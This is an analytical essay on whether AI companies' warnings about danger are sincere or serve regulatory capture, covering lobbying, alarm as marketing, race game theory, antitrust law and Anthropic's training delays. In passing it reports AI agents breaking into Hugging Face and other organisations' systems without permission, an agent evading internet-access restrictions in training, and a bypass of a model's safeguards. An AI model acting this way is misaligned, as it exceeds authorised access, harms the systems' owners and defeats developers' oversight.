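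The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere and that some companies may share their concerns, but still expects the resulting rules to burden small firms most.

Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before Amodei published his September essay. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that these would eliminate start-ups and open models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are published so that anyone can run them. In September he added that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", as Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports.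 If so, the inspectors would be friends of the industry. Vance said the companies' appeals for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", but IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* notes that he named no company and did not explain what any of them would gain. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because the rules originated with the companies.

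The usual argument that the rules would help Anthropic is that compliance has a fixed cost. If tests, audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August. A start-up with revenue of $40 million would pay half of its revenue. Kahn accepts that large firms bear such costs more easily but doesn't think this is reason enough to go without rules. San Francisco regulates its restaurants, and although big chains find the rules easier to follow, the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

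If Anthropic wanted to exclude start-ups in this way, it would ask for rules that cover them, but its proposals mostly exempt them. Amodei replied to Sacks and his allies in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, supports this claim. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the rules would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

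But in this example, a developer that had just passed $500 million in revenue would pay 4% of it, about 130 times the share Anthropic would pay. The exemption therefore protects start-ups only until they begin to threaten the leaders. Erickson also points out that Amodei's essay does not mention product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its products cause. Liability grows with a company's sales and the damage its products do, so it would be a heavier burden on Anthropic than on a start-up.

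Meta, which Erickson considers the most exposed competitor, could afford fixed costs such as audits, since by his figures it made more than $60 billion in profit last year. The rules could instead hurt it by restricting open models. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a law that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect forbid open ones. Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) argues that the big companies are campaigning against open models because these are the one form of competition they can't fully control. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models". Legislators can check whether a draft does this by asking whether a developer could still comply after publishing the weights.

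The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a stronger case that doesn't depend on small firms. Frontier companies spend heavily on training because each fears the others will overtake it. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less without losing its place. The magazine compares the plan with the railway cartels, which lobbied for laws requiring every company to publish its rates. This stopped members from secretly undercutting one another, and embedded evaluators might similarly reveal whether a rival was training faster than it had agreed to.

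A sincere company might want the same agreement, because slowing down alone could make it fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. We can therefore infer little about motive from the request for an agreement, but could infer more from the terms. Longer safety tests are clearly related to the danger, while fixing prices or dividing up customers would not be. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain kinds of safety conversation.

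The critics also disagree about the market. Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, but the Townhall column that quotes him describes AI as one of the most competitive sectors in America. The R Street Institute finds that the lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Two dominant companies could easily form a cartel, but they would have less need for government help to keep rivals out. In a crowded market, they would gain more from barriers to entry, but they would lose customers to rivals if they colluded. It is therefore hard to argue strongly both that the two companies are forming a cartel and that they want the government to keep rivals out.

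### What the companies lobbied for

The charge of capture can be tested against what the companies did when legislators proposed particular rules.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2021 | Makers and users of many AI systems | OpenAI lobbied to keep its general-purpose models out of the "high-risk" category |
| US licensing agency, 2023 | Developers of large models | Altman proposed it to the Senate |
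| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then gave it cautious support |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers of highly capable models | Anthropic supported it |
| Draft federal bill, 2026 | The largest developers | Anthropic wrote it |

The licensing agency Altman proposed looks most like regulatory capture. It would have issued licences for developing large models and set tests for those models to pass before release, and Econlib described these as barriers to entry. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If he had wanted licences mainly to keep competitors out, he would have had more reason to ask for them in 2025, when he had more competitors.

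SB 1047 would have required frontier developers, and almost no one else, to take precautions against catastrophes. Three of the largest companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalise developers for poor precautions before any harm occurred, and it came to favour the bill only after they amended it. In 2025 it backed SB 53, which has weaker requirements. That bill would require companies to publish their safety policies, report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

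The companies behaved more like firms that prefer mild rules and try to prevent harsh ones than like firms that want strict rules to shut out rivals. The R Street Institute also says that an industry may help write the law because it expects a costlier one if it stays away.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October 2026, fits this second motive better than the first. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over $1 billion of damage or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Developers could pay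 their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The botnet that Amodei publicly warned about might not meet the threshold. It would cause far more than $1 billion in damage, but he placed the danger 6 to 12 months away, which might not count as imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, including some of California's, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

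Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than anything other frontier companies had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal government work, answered critics after the first weekend of coverage. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, and that the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that his team was still working out whether they could become law. He also promised to narrow the override of state laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is stating what it asks for, and that such a weak opening position was a bad sign.

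Sacks and Mowshowitz both distrust Anthropic's lobbying, but their suspicions call for opposite responses. Legislators should loosen the rules if the company is asking for ones its rivals can't meet, as Sacks suspects, and tighten them if it is asking for ones it can easily meet itself, as Mowshowitz suspects. The draft is better evidence for Mowshowitz's suspicion.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, defended the companies against the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view. Amodei, by contrast, published his essay under his own name, and the president attacked it within days. The defence is less convincing for the draft bill, which Anthropic had shown privately to a few congressional offices. An agency that Congress created after a loud public debate could also grow close to the industry later,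 when few people were watching.

Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agrees with Tabarrok that the standard theory does not apply. He thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe it would be best for the world if their own company won, because they don't trust the others with very powerful AI. Their selfish motives happen to favor the same outcome. If Cowen is right, the executives are more honest than Sacks supposes, but legislators would still need to read their proposals carefully, because someone convinced that his rivals are dangerous has a good reason to write rules that hamper them.

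### Danger as advertising

A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, dismissed the warnings of 2026 as "hype and puffery", according to Goble (2026) in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*. Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, traces the practice to GPT-2, OpenAI's early text generator.

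OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay attracted a lot of publicity. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, which fits the idea that alarm attracts money, but the model's abilities may have impressed investors more than the warning did. OpenAI did not sell GPT-2, and waiting nine months was a small sacrifice when nobody knew how people would use it.

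In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations could use it. Mises Wire interpreted this as an attempt to get the government to favour Anthropic by presenting AI as inherently dangerous and the company as uniquely responsible. Restricting a product can also make it more desirable, and Vance complained that businesses were "desperate" for tools to defend themselves against Anthropic's models but could not get them. However, the claim about the model's abilities could be tested, and outsiders including the UK's AI Security Institute ran their own tests.

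Restricting a model also costs money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that a developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens that period (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Restricting Mythos would lose Anthropic money unless the publicity brought in at least as much as the lost sales, and outsiders can't work that out without the company's accounts.

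Some warnings make better advertisements than others. A bank might buy a model because it finds security flaws that no human expert has noticed. The bank would hardly be more eager to buy after learning that the developer's agents had broken into other organisations' systems without permission, as Anthropic admitted its agents had done. The theory that alarm is marketing therefore explains claims that models are powerful much better than it explains admissions that developers lost control of them, and Amodei's argument for pacing relies on both kinds of statement.

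The theory also suggests that alarm should rise when a company needs money. Altman's statements don't follow that pattern. In 2015, before he had an AI product to sell, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November, after OpenAI had received billions from Microsoft, he said he did not think we would all go extinct.

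Anthropic's timing is more suspicious. Amodei published his essay ten weeks before the listing of 19 November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to HotAir's hostile column *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). But he had been asking Congress for regulation since 2023, and the attack on Hugging Face in July gave him another reason to write that autumn. He also published the second essay and announced the delay in pretraining 11 days after the listing, when he could have stopped if he had wanted alarm only for the share sale. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he still owns shares and cares about their price. Now that the shares trade publicly, investors' reactions to his next warnings may show whether alarm raises that price.

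### What alarm costs the companies

Alarm also has costs, and a company that loses more from its warnings than it gains has little reason to give false ones.

Raising alarm can hurt AI companies by making the public more hostile to AI. The R Street Institute cites a Pew survey in which 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for adding to this hostility, which has increased opposition to data centres, and asked him to present AI more positively. Amodei answered that warnings from AI leaders were not the main cause. He blamed a "crisis of trust" and conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. His denial is convenient for someone who intends to keep issuing warnings, but his admission about unmet promises is against his interest.

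Alarm can also lead to rules companies don't want. Members of Congress have proposed heavy taxes on AI companies and a pause in frontier development, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Erickson, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's share filing was to list a backlash against AI as a business risk. Listing a risk proves little by itself, because companies have a legal incentive to mention any danger that shareholders might later sue over.

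Anthropic suffered a clearer loss in June 2026, when the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. According to thezvi, in *AI #173*, officials acted after learning of a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but the demonstration only got the model to find flaws that two less advanced models could also find. Anthropic had spent months warning the public about the dangers of such abilities, which may have made officials quicker to act. In May its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $900 million a week. The suspension cost it part of that, since older models stayed on sale.

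Sacks suggested another motive for slowing down. A severe cyberattack would expose OpenAI and Anthropic to enormous product-liability claims, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably, so more reliable models are "simply good business". Fear of liability is a selfish motive, but it makes sense only if the models could cause such an attack, so a company that slows down for this reason is giving evidence that it considers one possible. Of all the selfish motives critics have proposed, this one gives the least reason to disbelieve the warning.

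A single company could profit from raising alarm even if the alarm harms the industry as a whole. Hostility to data centres hurts every company that needs one, while a reputation for responsibility may benefit only Anthropic. That may be why Baker, who invests across the technology sector, is angrier about the warnings than Amodei's immediate rivals are.

### Distraction from present harms

Critics on the left argue instead that talk of extinction protects the companies from rules about discrimination, false information and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts cigarette makers, who asked for more research into present harm, with AI executives, who point to enormous harm in the future. In 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, such warnings made the problems legislators were discussing look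 small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the executives' warning about extinction and then praised voluntary rules that companies had helped to design.

Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the present effects of automated decisions and so competes with warnings of extinction for attention. He concedes that the executives are unlikely to have secretly agreed on the story and thinks they probably just saw that it worked. If they talked about extinction to escape regulation, they failed in this case. Parliament and the member states passed the AI Act in 2024 with its rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing still in place and new duties for the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Commission later tried to weaken the Act, but its main proposal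 came in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether alarm about an AI catastrophe distracts the public from the harm AI does now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), they describe three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to pick results that suit a theory. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its benefits or its immediate harms, such as bias. Participants then rated their concern about various risks.

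Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information. In every condition, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. These results are evidence against the idea that alarm about catastrophe crowds out other worries.

The experiments measured how worried people felt shortly after reading a few headlines. People can easily worry about two things at once, but a legislature has time to pass only so many bills. Anthropic's draft bill provides some evidence of distraction from present harms in legislation. The power it would create to block models covers three kinds of catastrophe but not fraud, as Mother Jones points out, and the bill would override some state laws on AI. Cimino says that the draft leaves states free to protect children and whistleblowers and keeps ordinary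 state liability law. If those exceptions survive, the bill will do less damage to protections against present harms than its critics fear.

### Who gains from calm

People who reassure the public about AI have interests too, and some of them are the loudest in accusing others of self-interest. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen used Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to attack those who call for AI regulation. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, which would bear some of the costs of that regulation. Andreessen may still be right about the bootleggers, and Amodei about the danger, because a speaker's interest in a claim does not make it false.

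Nvidia sells chips to almost every company developing advanced AI, so it would lose sales if they all cut back on training. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, but at an event described in the same article he insisted that no AI should be able to learn without "a human in the loop". The second remark deserves more weight because such a rule would restrict his customers.

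Developers of open models gain if governments don't require them to control what users do. The French start-up Mistral lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act in 2023, and the French and German governments, which wanted European champions in AI, supported its position. Trump and Vance both cite competition with China as a reason for caution about limits on AI. The US government has promised to win the AI race, so reassuring advice about the risks suits it. China's request for open and inclusive development also serves its own interests, because its companies publish popular open models and can't freely buy the best American chips.

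If self-interest explains why AI companies are alarmed, it should also explain why investors and chip sellers are calm, and to a large extent it does. The two sides don't cancel out, though. Huang has seen less of the unreleased models than Amodei has, but he also has no research team whose importance depends on the danger.

Both sides also spend money on politics. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fifteen months later, Brockman joined Altman in proposing limits on how intelligent AI systems could become. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic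 also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones, and at least $90,000 in California over a year to promote policies that favour building data centres.

Spending on this scale shows that a company really wants a policy, but not why. Anthropic would have reason to give $20 million to supporters of regulation if it believed its warnings or if it expected the rules to hurt its competitors. The backers of Leading the Future might believe that AI is safe, or expect to make their money before anything goes wrong.

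## If the companies believe their warnings, why do they not stop by themselves?

Anthropic's $20 million gift to supporters of regulation could have come from belief or from calculation. David Sacks proposed a clearer test of sincerity on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. He told Amodei and Altman that "you guys are the frontier" and that, by their own account, their lead was widening. He argued that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that demanding their preferred rules first would look like blackmail. Townhall quotes him as saying that if they didn't slow down, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Critics of the employees' statement had made a similar objection in July, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

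### What carrying on can show

A trawler skipper who warns that the cod will be gone in five years may believe it and still go fishing the next morning. If he stayed in port, the other boats would catch his share and the cod would disappear anyway.

Sacks drew only the conclusion about sincerity. Someone who goes further and concludes that the danger is unreal has to assume that a company that saw a real danger would stop alone, and the conclusion is only as strong as that assumption. Suppose such a company would stop alone 10% of the time, and a company that saw no danger would stop 2% of the time. They would carry on in 90% and 98% of cases, so the likelihood ratio of carrying on is 0.92. A listener who began with a 10% chance of danger should lower it to about 9.3%. If a company that saw a real danger would instead stop alone 90% of the time, with the 2% unchanged, the listener should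 lower the estimate to about 1%.

### Two games between two companies

Game theory can show when that assumption is reasonable. In a two-company game, A and B each choose to race or to slow down. The payoffs cover everything the companies care about, including money and survival. In each pair, A's payoff comes first.

| Choices | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
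| A races, B slows | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| A slows, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both slow | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the first game, if B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both companies know that the race is bad for them, but neither can improve its own result by slowing alone. They would both gain from an agreement to slow down, but each would also gain by breaking it, so the agreement would need penalties.

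The second game differs only in the payoffs when a company's rival slows. Now A gets 4 by joining in and only 3 by racing ahead, so it wants to slow if B does. It still wants to race if B races. No penalties are necessary here, but each company has to be fairly sure of the other. If p is the probability that B slows, then

A's payoff from slowing = 4p

A's payoff from racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

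Slowing is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above two-thirds. At 60% confidence, A would race even though both companies want the same outcome.

The game the AI companies are in depends mostly on what a company would win by racing alone. Racing alone is very attractive if the prize is a market, but much less so if the prize is a system that might kill its makers. A company that completely believed its warnings should therefore see itself in something like the second game. It could sensibly refuse to go first, but its refusal to join a slowdown it could verify would be hard to explain. Sacks's test requires the companies to go first, so they could fail it while believing everything they say.

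A selfless company might also refuse to stop if it thought its rivals were more dangerous. Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its decision to build a technology it fears as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Roger Dearnaley put illustrative numbers on the bet in a reply to StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In his example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does, so Anthropic would double the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%, by stopping alone.

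But the head of every company can make the same calculation, and Cowen thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk all do. If Altman sees an 80% chance of a good outcome with OpenAI in the lead and a 60% chance with Anthropic in the lead, the two companies will race each other in good conscience, though Altman and Amodei cannot both be right about which company is safer. Whichever is safer, the bet supports Amodei's request for a joint slowdown better than it supports racing, because neither company would hand the lead to the other by slowing down together.

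### How much safety a lead can buy

Real companies can also slow down by degrees. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each company has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest company builds the first very powerful AI. The chance that this goes well equals the winner's level of safety. A company values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a company considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

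Suppose there are two companies, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If e is 1 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under 0.1. That gives the follower a poor chance of a good outcome, but it gets nothing if the leader wins. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the follower gets half the value of the leader's safe victory and is less desperate. The leader can then go up to 0.4, because overtaking would require the follower to go down to 0.2, which is worth no more to it than half of 0.4. In general,

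leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If e were 0.2 or lower, this leader could take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional competitors can also increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that information about skill levels can increase it too. If skills are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, e is 1 and neither of two companies knows any skill level, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both levels, the winner's safety averages only about 0.33, because companies that learn they are close together cut more corners. Embedded evaluators could therefore intensify a race by reporting how capable each rival's models are. They could also calm one by reporting whether rivals are keeping to an agreement, though the model does not include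 agreements.

Sacks's challenge is strongest where it relies on Anthropic and OpenAI's lead over other companies. If they really are pulling away, they can put more work into safety without losing to a third company. But either could still lose to the other, and Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic can therefore put a few extra months into safety at most before OpenAI catches up, and possibly less if OpenAI is closer than Anthropic thinks.

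### What rivals may agree

The two companies could solve this problem by agreeing to slow down together. Sacks seems to have wanted this, since he wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". In the same post, he told them to stop pretending that antitrust law prevented such an agreement.

An agreement among the companies to stop together might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether the competitors had a good reason, and the executives who made it can go to prison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused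 to consider whether competition was dangerous and said that this argument should be made to Congress.

Antitrust enforcers have some reason to distrust rivals who want to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the carmakers settled. Competitors in many industries write safety standards together, so common tests for AI models would probably be legal. An agreement to limit how fast each company improves its models would be riskier, because it looks much more like an agreement to limit output.

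The Sherman Act does not stop a company from slowing down alone, or from copying a rival that has done so, as long as the two have no understanding. Companies may also jointly ask Congress for a law. Sacks was therefore right that Anthropic needs no permission to slow down by itself, but the first game shows why it might not want to. An agreement between the two companies could change its mind, but they would need legal cover, or at least legal advice, to make one.

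### The pauses before November

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whether or not its competitors did the same. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change fits the race model, in which only a company with a lead can be careful without losing. It equally fits a company that found its promise becoming harder to keep. The old promise was easy to keep while models were weak, and Anthropic removed it as the race grew closer, so the episode counts somewhat against the company's willingness to make sacrifices for its beliefs. It also shows that a promise to pause in the future is worth little when the company that made it can edit the text. The software developer who writes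 the newsletter Tech Trenches called a pledge that depended on every rival doing the same "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Delays a company has already made are better evidence that it believes its warnings than promises to delay. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time and became the better-known company. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Both accounts come from Amodei, and the publicity from withholding a model as too dangerous may have offset part of the second loss. But a company that cared only about being first would have had little reason to wait six months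 in a new market.

OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer and autumn without waiting for rivals. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it took a two-week break from the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced another pause in training and tool use by its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

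These pauses fit the selfish motive that Sacks suggested, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has reason to stop alone. Anthropic behaved similarly after four of its models reached live computer systems during tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that it suspended some evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. A company has less reason to stop alone to prevent a catastrophe that harms everyone, because it would bear the whole cost of stopping and get only a small part of the benefit. The pauses are therefore good evidence that both companies believe their current models can misbehave badly. They are much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI expects extinction, since a company worried only about its liability would have done the same.

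### The six-week delay

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is closer to what Sacks asked for. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It had therefore moved the start from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had forced the decision, and that he would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

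*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a delay to a model's release. Amodei listed paused releases separately, as cases where Anthropic's filters against misuse were not yet good enough. The distinction matters because a company loses sales at once if it holds back a finished model, but only months later, and perhaps fewer of them, if it starts pretraining late.

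Before it sold shares, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. The disclosure appeared among the risks to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) also reports it. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay that later became the centrepiece of an essay. That is likely, because the dates are compatible and both accounts mention theft, but it is an inference. If it is right, Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before the essay appeared.

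Long lists of risks are common in such filings, as Jay Ritter of the University of Florida notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But most of the items describe what might happen, whereas the company reported the delay as something it had already done. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company over a false statement of an important fact in the filing that contains its prospectus, without proving that it lied on purpose. The banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated properly, so their lawyers had a reason to ask for documents. For this reason, the writer of Tech Trenches, who is hostile to Anthropic, accepts that the company did postpone something.

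The reason given in the prospectus is less helpful to Amodei. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and a company that thought AI was perfectly safe would still protect them from thieves. Stolen weights are also a danger to the public, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards, but we can't tell from the precaution alone which concern came first. The work on alignment would be better evidence, and as reported, only the November disclosure mentions it.

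No outsider has confirmed the dates. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Someone replying to StanislavKrym asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". The company might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to later training stages, as it would have done anyway. In that case, the chips would have stayed busy and the delay would have cost almost nothing.

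Other replies defended the company. One commenter thought someone inside would expose a fake pause, and another thought Anthropic would be foolish to throw away its reputation for so small a gain. Dearnaley considered the transfer of staff stronger evidence than the timing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. That is only about 2% of a workforce of roughly 5,300, although it must be a larger share of the researchers. The transfer would be hard to fake, because everyone involved would know what they were working on in the new year.

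Outside evaluators could settle the matter. Amodei wrote that METR and others now have employee-like access at Anthropic. They could compare the schedule from early autumn with the date pretraining begins, check what the chips were used for in between, and publish the answer without revealing anything useful to competitors. Until someone does, the evidence for the six weeks is testimony, made more credible by the legal risk of lying in a prospectus.

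The cost of the delay depends on how it affected the next model's sales. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. If that share applies to the third quarter's $16.8 billion, recent models earn about $1 billion a week. A six-week delay that lost a tenth of those sales would cost about $600 million. The true figure could be much lower, because customers might wait or keep using older models. It would also be lower if competitors were delayed at the same time, and Dearnaley noted that OpenAI had lost about as many weeks to its own safety problems that autumn.

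Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is no evidence that the delay hurt the company, but it is also poor evidence that the delay was no sacrifice or that raising the alarm is profitable. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. Attentive investors had also known of a delay since October, so the news in the essay was mostly Amodei's plan for legislation.

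The delay also counts against a prediction in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi, one of Anthropic's more sympathetic critics. After reading the whole prospectus in October, he concluded that the company would admit evaluators but would not slow frontier development alone. He also found that its central business plan was recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. Anthropic then announced that it had slowed down alone, but only by six weeks and while still pursuing recursive self-improvement. We would expect roughly this from a company that believes in the danger and also believes that it has to win.

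Amodei has never accepted that sincerity would require him to stop altogether. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great and he thinks it can be made safe. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Sacks's test is therefore too strict for Amodei's actual warning, that the danger is serious at the present speed. Outsiders could better judge his promise to stop if he named the test results that would change his mind.

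### Fourteen days without the newest model

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called the wait an experiment, and he wants Congress to impose a longer one on every frontier company.

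The restriction is a small burden on Anthropic. For two weeks its researchers have to keep using the previous model, which was the best they had until then. They can use the new one for alignment and security work immediately, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The boundary is not obvious. For example, if Claude writes software that catches errors in training runs, the next model may be both safer and finished sooner. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic is known to check that it waits the 14 days or to log which jobs used the new model.

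A rule this easy to adopt is weak evidence of belief, since a company that thought recursive self-improvement was harmless could follow it for the good publicity. The rule is more useful as a trial of whether anyone can enforce a waiting period. If Anthropic recorded every use of a new model during the two weeks and let its evaluators publish the disputed cases, rivals and legislators could find out. In the second game, each company needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will slow down before it does so itself. Such records would give OpenAI a reason to be confident in Anthropic, which Amodei's essay cannot do.

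## How much of the evidence of danger can be checked without trusting the companies?

People don't have to trust an AI company to know that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Other evidence of danger depends more on the companies, because they decide who may test their unreleased models and read their internal records.

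| Evidence | Who produced it | Who paid | What AI companies controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | METR | METR's donors | OpenAI's records of its agents |
| Tests of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The UK's AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Access to the model |
| Study of the pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | METR | METR's donors | The internal data, and how much of it METR could publish |
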